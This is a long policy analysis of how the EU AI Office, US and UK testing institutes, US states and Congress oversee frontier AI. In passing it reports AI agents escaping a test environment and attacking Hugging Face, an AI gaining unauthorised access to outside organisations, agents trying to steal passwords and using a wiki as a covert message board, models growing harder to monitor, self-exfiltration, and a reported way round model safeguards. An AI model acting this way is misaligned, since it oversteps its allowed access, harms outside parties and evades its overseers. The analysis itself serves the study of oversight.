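The Office can now demand documents, test a model itself or hire others to do so, and order a provider to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, adds that providers can also be fined for misleading answers or for refusing access to a model. Before issuing an order, the Office will usually hold talks in which the provider can offer commitments,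 which the Commission can make binding.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining these powers. The requests went to more than 30 providers, mostly companies not already in informal contact with the Office.

OpenAI and Anthropic later received requests over two incidents that summer. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that both companies had volunteered documents, but the Office judged them insufficient.

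In November the Commission sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents had happened, which ones had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes these questions and an open letter that urged EU leaders to follow them up with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

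Three months of questions is a reasonable start for a new enforcer, and much faster progress than the Department of Homeland Security made in its first five years of regulating chemical plants. But asking questions is easier than verifying the answers. The open letter points out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

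The Office has 145 staff, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that 38 more people would begin monitoring companies, but according to Soares these posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The Office can also call on a lead scientific adviser from Oxford and a panel of 60 independent scientists, who are barred from having ties to AI providers. By September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

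### What counts as a serious incident

As of July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The European duty depends on the words "serious incident", which the Act defines as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

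- a person's death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act treats a model as one component of a system, and a system as a particular setup that people can use. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that lawmakers wrote the definition for systems and did not adapt it when they added the chapter on models.

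They use the Hugging Face break-in as an example. About 1,200 AI agents had escaped their isolation from one another, and 700 of them joined the attack. Nobody died, Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure under EU law, and there is no public evidence of a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. That leaves harm to property, which here seems to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, then, the law did not require anyone to report one of the most alarming AI incidents so far.

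The Commission has tried to fix the definition with guidelines that count "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to a model or its physical infrastructure. One of its examples is self-exfiltration, where a model copies itself out of a secure environment. Bastians and Herbosch infer from this that a model can be the attacker as well as the target. The Code of Practice contains a similar rule. This reading makes sense because the reports are meant to tell the regulator about systemic risks. But neither the guidelines nor the Code binds the courts, and a company facing a fine could argue that the Commission had added a fifth outcome to the four in the definition.

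Another difficulty is that the Act mainly covers models on the EU market. An internal OpenAI model that the company did not intend to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way, also took part. Bastians and Herbosch argue that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident within the Act, since a report that omitted the internal model would leave out relevant information. This is persuasive, but Sol's involvement was a coincidence, and the duty to report would have been much less certain if only internal models had taken part.

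OpenAI's reporting has been uneven, perhaps partly for this reason.

| Incident that came to light in 2026 | Did OpenAI tell the AI Office? |
|---|---|
| Agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software packages, and some tried to steal passwords | No formal report |
| Breach of an Australian government health portal | OpenAI has not said |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Yes |
| Agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board | Yes, on an undisclosed date |

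Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the Commission knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI. It also notes that the law does not make clear how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it. The missing report shows that OpenAI could reach its own view of what the law required, but it does not prove that the company broke the law.

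Near misses are the least well covered, because all four outcomes require that something has already gone wrong. If an agent got into the controls of a power station and an engineer stopped it before the power failed, none of the four would have occurred. The guidelines might cover the intrusion as a cybersecurity breach, but they have no similar provision for a model that nearly gives someone a working recipe for a pathogen. The Commission's reporting template asks for data on near misses, but only in an annex to a report on a serious incident, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Office may therefore learn about the warnings only after the event they warned of, as the American nuclear regulator did at Three Mile Island.

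Signatories of the Code must also report the results of their model evaluations, which fills part of the gap. Bastians and Herbosch want the Commission to also require a report whenever a near miss reveals a material increase in systemic risk. That test would be hard to apply, and a developer could easily decide that an embarrassing event did not meet it. A list of observable events, such as a model leaving its test environment, would be clearer, although the Office would need enough staff to read the additional reports.

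The two researchers also suggest rewarding companies that report. At present a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it does not protect the company either. Aviation regulators shield people from sanctions when they report incidents, and the Commission could offer a milder version by promising to treat a company as acting in good faith if it reports everything. That might bring in more reports than a better definition would, because outsiders are unlikely to discover an incident inside a laboratory.

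### Bolted on, or adapted?

Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's principal drafter at the Commission, thinks lawmakers should have started a careful, separate process for general-purpose AI. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* draws on a 2025 interview in which Mazzini described enormous time pressure after ChatGPT appeared, with elections due in 2024 and everyone wanting to pass a law quickly. The article concludes that lawmakers "bolted" a new section onto a nearly finished law without rethinking its categories, and that this led to hundreds of pages of non-binding guidelines and templates.

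Uuk replies that the law adapted as it should to technology that changed during negotiations. Lawmakers knew about the gap before ChatGPT, worked on it for two years, and left the details to a Code and an Office that can update them. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which helped to shape these rules, and so is partly defending the institute's own work. But the dates support the argument, since the Council had already agreed on duties for general-purpose systems within days of ChatGPT's release.

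The serious-incident definition is the best evidence for the critics, since a separate law on frontier models would hardly have defined incidents in terms of systems alone. But a separate law would have needed a new Commission proposal and several more years of negotiation, and might never have passed. In that case the EU's main tool in the summer of 2026 would have been data protection law, which Italy had used against ChatGPT in 2023. Adding the chapter to a bill already under negotiation probably gave the EU its powers in time, though one drawback was a faulty definition. The definition can be repaired, but a year after the reporting duty began to apply, the Commission had done so only with guidelines, which counts against Uuk's account.

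### The digital omnibus

The older half of the Act, which covers high-risk systems, soon met delays and opposition. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards for these systems. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single contact point. Business groups and politicians complained about the burden on companies. In September 2025 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister whose report on Europe's economy had become a reference point for reformers, called for suspending the high-risk rules.

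The Commission proposed a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus that November. It became law as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply.

| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
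| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The omnibus also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent and those that produce child sexual abuse material. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, it gave the AI Office sole oversight of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as oversight of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. When a developer's chatbot causes trouble, the same regulator can now examine both the chatbot and the model it runs on.

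The Act's older product safety rules seem to have shielded its newer rules for general-purpose models to some extent. Critics concentrated on the high-risk rules, which affect hospitals, schools and employers across Europe, while the duties on models with systemic risk fall on a few companies, many of them American. Legislators could answer the complaints by delaying the high-risk rules. Alarm over the break-in at Hugging Face cannot explain why the model rules kept their dates, because the EU had adopted the omnibus before the break-in became public.

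A simpler explanation is that the rules for general-purpose models were ready. Missing standards were one of the official reasons for the delay, and these rules did not depend on them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) notes that the Commission has not requested standards for these models and points providers to the Code instead. Both explanations are probably partly true, and nothing in the record clearly shows how much each one mattered.

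Because the model rules were in the same statute, they were also exposed to a campaign that was mostly about something else. Mazzini, for example, wanted to stop the Act and undo even the parts that already applied. Once legislators reopen a law, they can amend any of it, and they are likely to reopen this one. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the omnibus changes more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels only delayed the problem. If that is right, the same complaints will return as December 2027 approaches. Legislators have already postponed the high-risk rules, so they may make concessions elsewhere in the Act next time.

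### The Act on the five measures

*Authority* is strong over models on the European market. Unlike the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which approves reactors in advance, the Office does not approve models before release, but it can demand access and order a recall. Its power over internal models is doubtful. A recall would not have affected the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had never put it on sale.

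The AI Office's *capacity* is respectable for a young regulator but small for the task. Its AI safety team is about the size of the FTC's privacy group, and it has to assess models from some of the world's richest companies. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that the Office should concentrate its few enforcement staff on the developers of the most capable models.

The *priority* of catastrophic risk is high in the safety team, whose main purpose is to address it, but less secure higher up in the Office and the Commission. The Office also promotes innovation and enforces rules on deepfakes and chatbots, and the omnibus has added to these tasks. The Commission also conducts the EU's trade policy. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google in July 2026, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". An order to withdraw an American model could bring a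 similar threat, so safety decisions may depend on officials who are also worried about tariffs.

*Fit* is much better than it would have been under the 2021 proposal, because the chapter regulates the model itself and lists loss of control and weapons among the risks. The worst flaw is the definition of an incident, followed by uncertainty about how the chapter applies to internal models.

*Durability* varies across the arrangement. Repealing the chapter would require a Commission proposal and the agreement of the Parliament and the Council, and Silicon Continent complains that the people who fought over the Act are unwilling to admit mistakes in it. Still, the omnibus went from proposal to law in about eight months. The Code and the guidelines are easier to change, which helps the Commission keep up with the technology but would also let a less committed Commission weaken the rules without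 a vote.

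## Government AI testing institutes in the United States and the United Kingdom

The United States and the United Kingdom set up AI testing institutes inside existing government departments and gave them no regulatory powers, so both depend on developers to share their models voluntarily. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses. By late 2026 the British institute had a large technical staff, while the American one had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

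### A testing centre inside a standards agency

The US government announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. NIST develops measurement methods and technical standards, most of them voluntary. Companies are used to working with it because it does not punish them, and its measurements are credible because it has no product to sell. It has, for example, compared the accuracy of rival suppliers' face recognition software for many years.

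This reputation probably helped the institute get access to models. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it test major new models before and after release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested a model from each company.

NIST has continued to develop its own tests. In July, it launched a service that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Such data are useful because a model may have seen the questions in a public test during training.

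Ties to industry bring in expertise that a small centre could not afford, but they also bring conflicts of interest. In October 2026 Scale AI published a test called DualChem, which should help agencies judge the risks of using AI in chemistry. It was the first test from Scale's partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale sells services to AI developers, and Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49 per cent of the company in 2025.

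NIST cannot make a developer hand over a model, fix a fault or delay a release. If the centre finds something dangerous, it can only tell the developer and other parts of the government.

### New names and missions without a new law

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He made it the industry's main contact in government and gave it the job of assessing foreign AI systems as well as American ones. It kept its voluntary agreements and its tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. The change was close to what Mahoney and Thelen call conversion, in which an existing institution is redirected to new purposes. It was easy to make because no statute had ever set the institute's mission, so Lutnick's announcement was enough. Bills in Congress would put the mission into law.

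The centre's position worsened in 2026. In April a new director lost the job within days of getting it (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

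In June the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Some results may reasonably be kept secret, since a detailed account of how a model hacks computers could help criminals. But stopping all the reports also hides harmless findings and prevents outsiders from checking the centre's work. Members of Congress began asking about the halt in August. By then OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

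The centre then received its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

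Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and prominence. Both could happen, but the centre has no legal powers, so its influence depends largely on whether people trust its findings. That trust will fall if the White House decides what the centre may publish.

### Testing before release

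On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary process for testing the hacking abilities of the most capable models before release. The order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives most of the work to other agencies. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA must develop a classified test of cyber capabilities, and they only have to consult the Commerce Department, acting through NIST. The consultation requirement was added late in the drafting, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

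The agencies set a threshold, and the NSA's director decides which models exceed it. The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the model goes to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. These partners get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. An earlier draft allowed the government 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14.

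The NSA is a sensible choice for judging cyberattacks because it has classified knowledge that NIST lacks. But the test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model whose main danger is its knowledge of biology could stay below the threshold.

Another problem, raised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. The article recommends that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. These centres do not depend on AI developers for money, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which also contains the NSA. They would probably be better at finding technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

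The Trump administration finished designing its voluntary AI safety tests in early August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the administration did not immediately explain how it would measure or report the results. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished in September. That month, Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" but did not say how the government would monitor it.

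On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and three other officials. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it will consult groups including AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers and religious organisations. It has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Its creation shows that AI had become a higher priority for the president, but it gave the government no new power over developers.

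### A reporting duty from a Korean War law

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing the most capable models or intended to. Companies had to describe their training runs, their security measures, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. The initial reporting threshold for most models was 10^26 training operations, a figure California later used in SB 53.

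The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. Section 705 lets the president collect information for national defence "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The department had mostly used this power for one-off surveys of industries that supply the military.

The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a research organisation, examined this duty in its 2024 survey, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. Republicans and some industry groups had argued that the act was meant to promote production, not restrict it, and that AI was not a national emergency. LawAI found these arguments weak but agreed that a permanent reporting duty in peacetime was unusual.

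The department was requiring reports by late January 2024. That September it proposed a rule to make them quarterly but never completed it. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending the reporting duty after about a year. He could do this without Congress because it was a presidential order. The act was also due to expire in September 2025 unless Congress renewed it.

### How far the old powers reach

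LawAI asked whether the government could use existing laws to track and license advanced chips, the training of frontier models and their release. It concluded that existing laws were not enough, but found several powers that could cover part of this work.

| Existing power | What it could do | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Compel information, and protect approved safety agreements between companies from antitrust suits | Using it to license models would be unprecedented |
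| Export controls | Require a licence before a company exports a model | Published software is generally exempt, and some restrictions may violate free speech |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Restrict dealings with foreigners in a declared emergency | The threat must come largely from abroad, and "informational materials" are exempt |
| Conditions on federal contracts | Require safety practices or outside audits | A developer can refuse the contract |
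| Review of foreign investment | Block foreign stakes in AI companies | It concerns who owns a company, not how safe its models are |
| Atomic Energy Act | Restrict models that can produce secret data on nuclear weapons | It covers one hazard, and a ban could violate free speech |
| Biological and chemical weapons laws | Ask a court to block a model's release | The government may have to prove that the developer knowingly helped weapon makers |

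LawAI also considered the FTC's consumer protection powers and the Select Agent Program, which have similar limits. Most of these powers apply only to foreigners, companies that want federal money, or a particular kind of weapon. None clearly lets the government stop a privately funded American company from releasing a dangerous model to Americans or using one internally.

### The export letter of June 2026

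LawAI expected new uses of export controls soon. It also described a fast way to impose them, an "is informed" letter, in which the government notifies a single company that it now needs a licence. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent one to Anthropic, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

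According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another American company had reportedly warned officials of a way around the safeguards on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that would let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic could not quickly identify and block only foreigners, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Four days later it lifted the restrictions on both models, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

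The letter worked quickly, but its legal basis was doubtful. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Egan, 2026), by a former State Department legal adviser, calls the controls unprecedented. The main question is whether a company exports a model when a foreigner sends it a question and receives an answer. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have it.

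Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the department might respond that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. But people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, and the regulations do not count showing that version to a foreigner as an export. The letter also restricted foreigners from every country, although it relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

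Like Italy's privacy regulator, the department had to describe the hazard in terms of its own law. American criminals could misuse the models as easily as foreign criminals could, but the department's powers concerned exports, so its restrictions applied to foreigners.

### The end of Chevron deference

Stretching an old law to cover AI became riskier in June 2024, when the Supreme Court overruled its 1984 *Chevron* decision in *Loper Bright*. Under *Chevron*, judges had to accept the responsible agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can still consider an agency's expertise, particularly if its view has been consistent for a long time, and they must respect discretion that Congress has clearly given it.

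The effect depends on the statute. The Defense Production Act expressly lets the president decide what information is necessary, so a reporting duty based on it might still be upheld. The export letter is more vulnerable because it depends on the meaning of words such as "release", and the department's own past opinions support the opposite reading. A health department that tried to license AI models under the select agent law would be even less likely to succeed. LawAI expected courts to reject such an attempt even before *Loper Bright*.

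Export controls have some protection from challenges based on *Loper Bright*. That ruling interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging agency decisions, and Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the act's provisions on judicial review. A challenger may therefore have to show that the department exceeded its powers altogether, which is harder than showing that it misinterpreted a term in the statute.

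### Britain's regulators and its institute

The British government left most AI oversight to existing regulators. Its March 2023 white paper set out five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. Regulators of finance, medicines, personal data and other fields were to apply these under the laws they already enforced. The principles were not binding, though the government considered requiring regulators to take account of them at a later date.

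This plan suits narrow AI for the reasons Corrigan and Daniels give, but it left no regulator with general responsibility for the companies that train frontier models. In February 2024, the government acknowledged that highly capable general-purpose models might eventually need binding rules.

The UK government created a separate body to study AI models. A taskforce set up in 2023 with £100 million became the AI Safety Institute that November, at the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute, told it to concentrate on crime and national security, and dropped bias and free speech from its work. As in the United States, the change required no new law, but the institute kept its staff and core programme. It had more than 100 technical staff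 in 2025.

Before it won the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. Ministers later spoke of giving the institute a basis in law and making the voluntary testing agreements binding, but the government kept postponing a bill.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham's statement *We need to draw a line in the sand*, dated 30 November 2026, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human oversight and independent checks. A parliamentary committee had called for a British AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

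### What voluntary access has achieved

Voluntary testing has found faults, and developers have fixed some of them. In 2025 the American centre found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the computer. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) covers a wider range of models. The institute's researchers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested. But experts needed only 10 minutes to get help with biological misuse from one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Safeguards can evidently improve quickly, though the comparison does not show how much the institute's work contributed.

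The arrangement's weakness is that developers choose which models to share, when, and for how long. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had not given the British institute their latest models before release, despite the commitments made at Bletchley Park. Access improved later that year, but a developer can still hold back a model it uses only internally, as OpenAI did with the model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

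### Would legal powers spoil the cooperation?

The usual argument against giving the British institute regulatory powers is that companies would share less with it. They may now let its researchers test unfinished models or switch off safeguards to see what a model can do. If those researchers could impose fines, company lawyers would want to limit their access. The institute might also find it harder to recruit scientists who want to do research.

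The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, argued in 2024 that testing needed legal backing, including a right of access and the power to block the release of unsafe products. Without legal backing, a company can stop cooperating just when its test results become worrying.

The American chemical cases suggest that a power to obtain information does less harm than a power to punish. The Chemical Safety Board can demand evidence but cannot fine anyone, and the industry has lobbied to keep the board. The anti-terrorism programme could impose fines but rarely did, and many companies valued its inspectors. These industries depended less on trade secrets than AI developers do, so the comparison is rough.

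The Anthropic letter offers mixed evidence on the same point. Two weeks after the letter, another developer said it had shown its new models to the government and, at officials' request, was releasing them first to a small group of partners. The threat of compulsion may well have encouraged this cooperation. But a developer that expects a bad test result to lead to a secret order has good reason to show the government less. In the US, the testing centre and the export control office are in the same department.

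A government could reduce this conflict by giving the institute a legal right of access and leaving penalties to a separate regulator with published criteria. The two would have to be separate in practice, because companies would treat the institute as part of the regulator if the regulator automatically received every test result. As a compromise, the institute could pass on only results above a stated level of danger and let companies fix lesser faults in private.

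### Both institutes on the five measures

| | US centre | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | None over developers | None over developers |
| Capacity | Weak, with $10 million a year and no permanent head | Good, with about eight times the budget |
| Priority | Dependent on the White House | High within the institute |
| Fit | Good for known dangers, poorer for internal models | Broad, but also poor for internal models |
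| Durability | Low | Low in law, better in practice |

The institutes' lack of authority is serious because neither country has a national regulator that can act on their findings. In contrast, OSHA and EPA can act on the findings of the Chemical Safety Board.

The British institute's capacity shows that a government can build technical expertise inside an existing department within a few years if it provides the money. In the United States, the NSA and CISA add expertise, but only on cyberattacks.

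Both host departments also promote their countries' technology industries, and this role could threaten the *priority* of safety. The British institute has avoided most of this conflict because it neither licenses nor punishes companies. The conflict would grow if the institute gained power over releases.

*Fit* is good in one important respect, since both institutes test the model itself without waiting for someone to misuse it. But a test before release comes too late if the model has already caused harm inside the developer's network.

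Neither institute has a statute of its own, but they differ in *durability*. The British institute kept its budget and staff when the governing party changed in 2024, so a body can last without a law if successive governments want it. The American centre has had three names in three years, and the administration could stop its public reports without asking Congress. A statute could require the centre to publish its findings and make it harder for a president to change its mission, though it would not guarantee more money.

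## US state laws and bills in Congress: which office should oversee frontier AI

Three states have passed laws that impose binding requirements on frontier AI developers, which the American testing centre has no power to do. Each state has assigned oversight to an agency that already had other duties. Congress is considering several bills that differ on which office should oversee developers and whether the state laws should remain in force.

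### Two emergency agencies and a bank regulator

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives incident reports and large developers' summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law does not create a dedicated AI office within Cal OES or provide fees to pay for one. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

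New York chose a financial regulator to oversee frontier AI. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally gave the attorney general access to developers' full safety plans. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version gives that role to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The office can write rules, must publish an annual report, and is funded by fees on developers, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

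New York's Department of Financial Services is a plausible place to oversee frontier AI, although it mainly regulates banks and insurers. It already charges the firms it supervises, and since 2017 it has required them to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline the RAISE Act sets for AI developers to report safety incidents. It has little experience judging whether a model has deceived its developer, but the fees should let it hire people who can.

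Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. According to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), developers must report incidents to both the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which also receives regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The agency licenses radioactive materials, so it has some experience as a technical regulator. But Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, predicts in its guide *IL AI Safety Measures Act* that the agency will need a new regulatory function for AI.

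| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Host | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
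| First annual public report | From January 2027 | Date not fixed here | January 2029 |

In Illinois, the official who can sue receives incident reports directly, which is one advantage over California. The attorney general has sole power to enforce the Illinois law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). In California, a case may depend on Cal OES noticing a problem and passing it on.

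The penalties are small. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of a company that meets California's $500 million threshold. New York's penalties were originally $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the three laws share a template, and they also share some of its faults. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* shows that New York, like California, counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in at Hugging Face, which SB 53 did not cover, might therefore have fallen outside New York's law too. But Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state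 to require independent safety audits.

Little public evidence yet shows how well these state laws work. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that New York had opened registration for large developers, but the main duties there and in Illinois have not begun. California's law has applied for 11 months, but it exempts incident reports from public records requests, and Cal OES will not publish its first anonymised summary until 2027.

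### The search for a federal host

In spring 2026 the White House asked Congress not to create a new federal body with power to write AI rules. According to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, the White House preferred existing agencies and industry-led standards. Because the president can veto a bill, legislators had a strong reason to look for an existing federal office to oversee AI. Mahoney and Thelen would expect this, since strong vetoes tend to lead to additions to existing institutions.

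Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act in June. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the draft would have put the testing centre into law and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, about ten times its present budget. The centre could also have charged fees and paid technical experts more than the normal civil service pay scale allows. An authorisation only permits Congress to provide money later, but it gives supporters a figure to ask for.

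The draft would have given the centre a new role, receiving incident reports and licensing the private auditors who check developers' safety measures. The Institute for Law & AI calls this role "quasi-regulatory" and notes that the centre would have left NIST. The move would have protected NIST's reputation as a neutral source of measurements, but companies might have become more guarded with the centre.

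A narrower Obernolte bill, apparently H.R. 9363, would put the centre into law, which would make it harder to rename or redirect, but would not give it control over the whole field. The House Science Committee advanced the bill on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal chose the Department of Energy to oversee frontier AI in their 2025 bill. It would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department's national laboratories have secure computers and expertise in nuclear weapons, which makes them a good place to test for some catastrophic risks, although the department also promotes AI in scientific research.

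Two later proposals say more about the government's powers than about which office should hold them. The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined on 19 November, would require safety frameworks and incident reports and let the government stop a model in an emergency. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) does not name the responsible agency. Anthropic had circulated a weaker draft, which Politico published in October. Under that draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and auditors would not need a licence.

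| Proposal | Host | Main power over models or developers |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Testing centre, outside NIST | License auditors and receive their findings |
| H.R. 9363 | Testing centre | None added over developers, as far as its stated purpose goes |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Under secretary in the Commerce Department | Set minimum rules, with emergency orders from the commerce secretary |
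| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Energy Department | Test models before release |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Not named in the announcement | Stop a model in an emergency |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Courts decide on blocking a model | Block a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |

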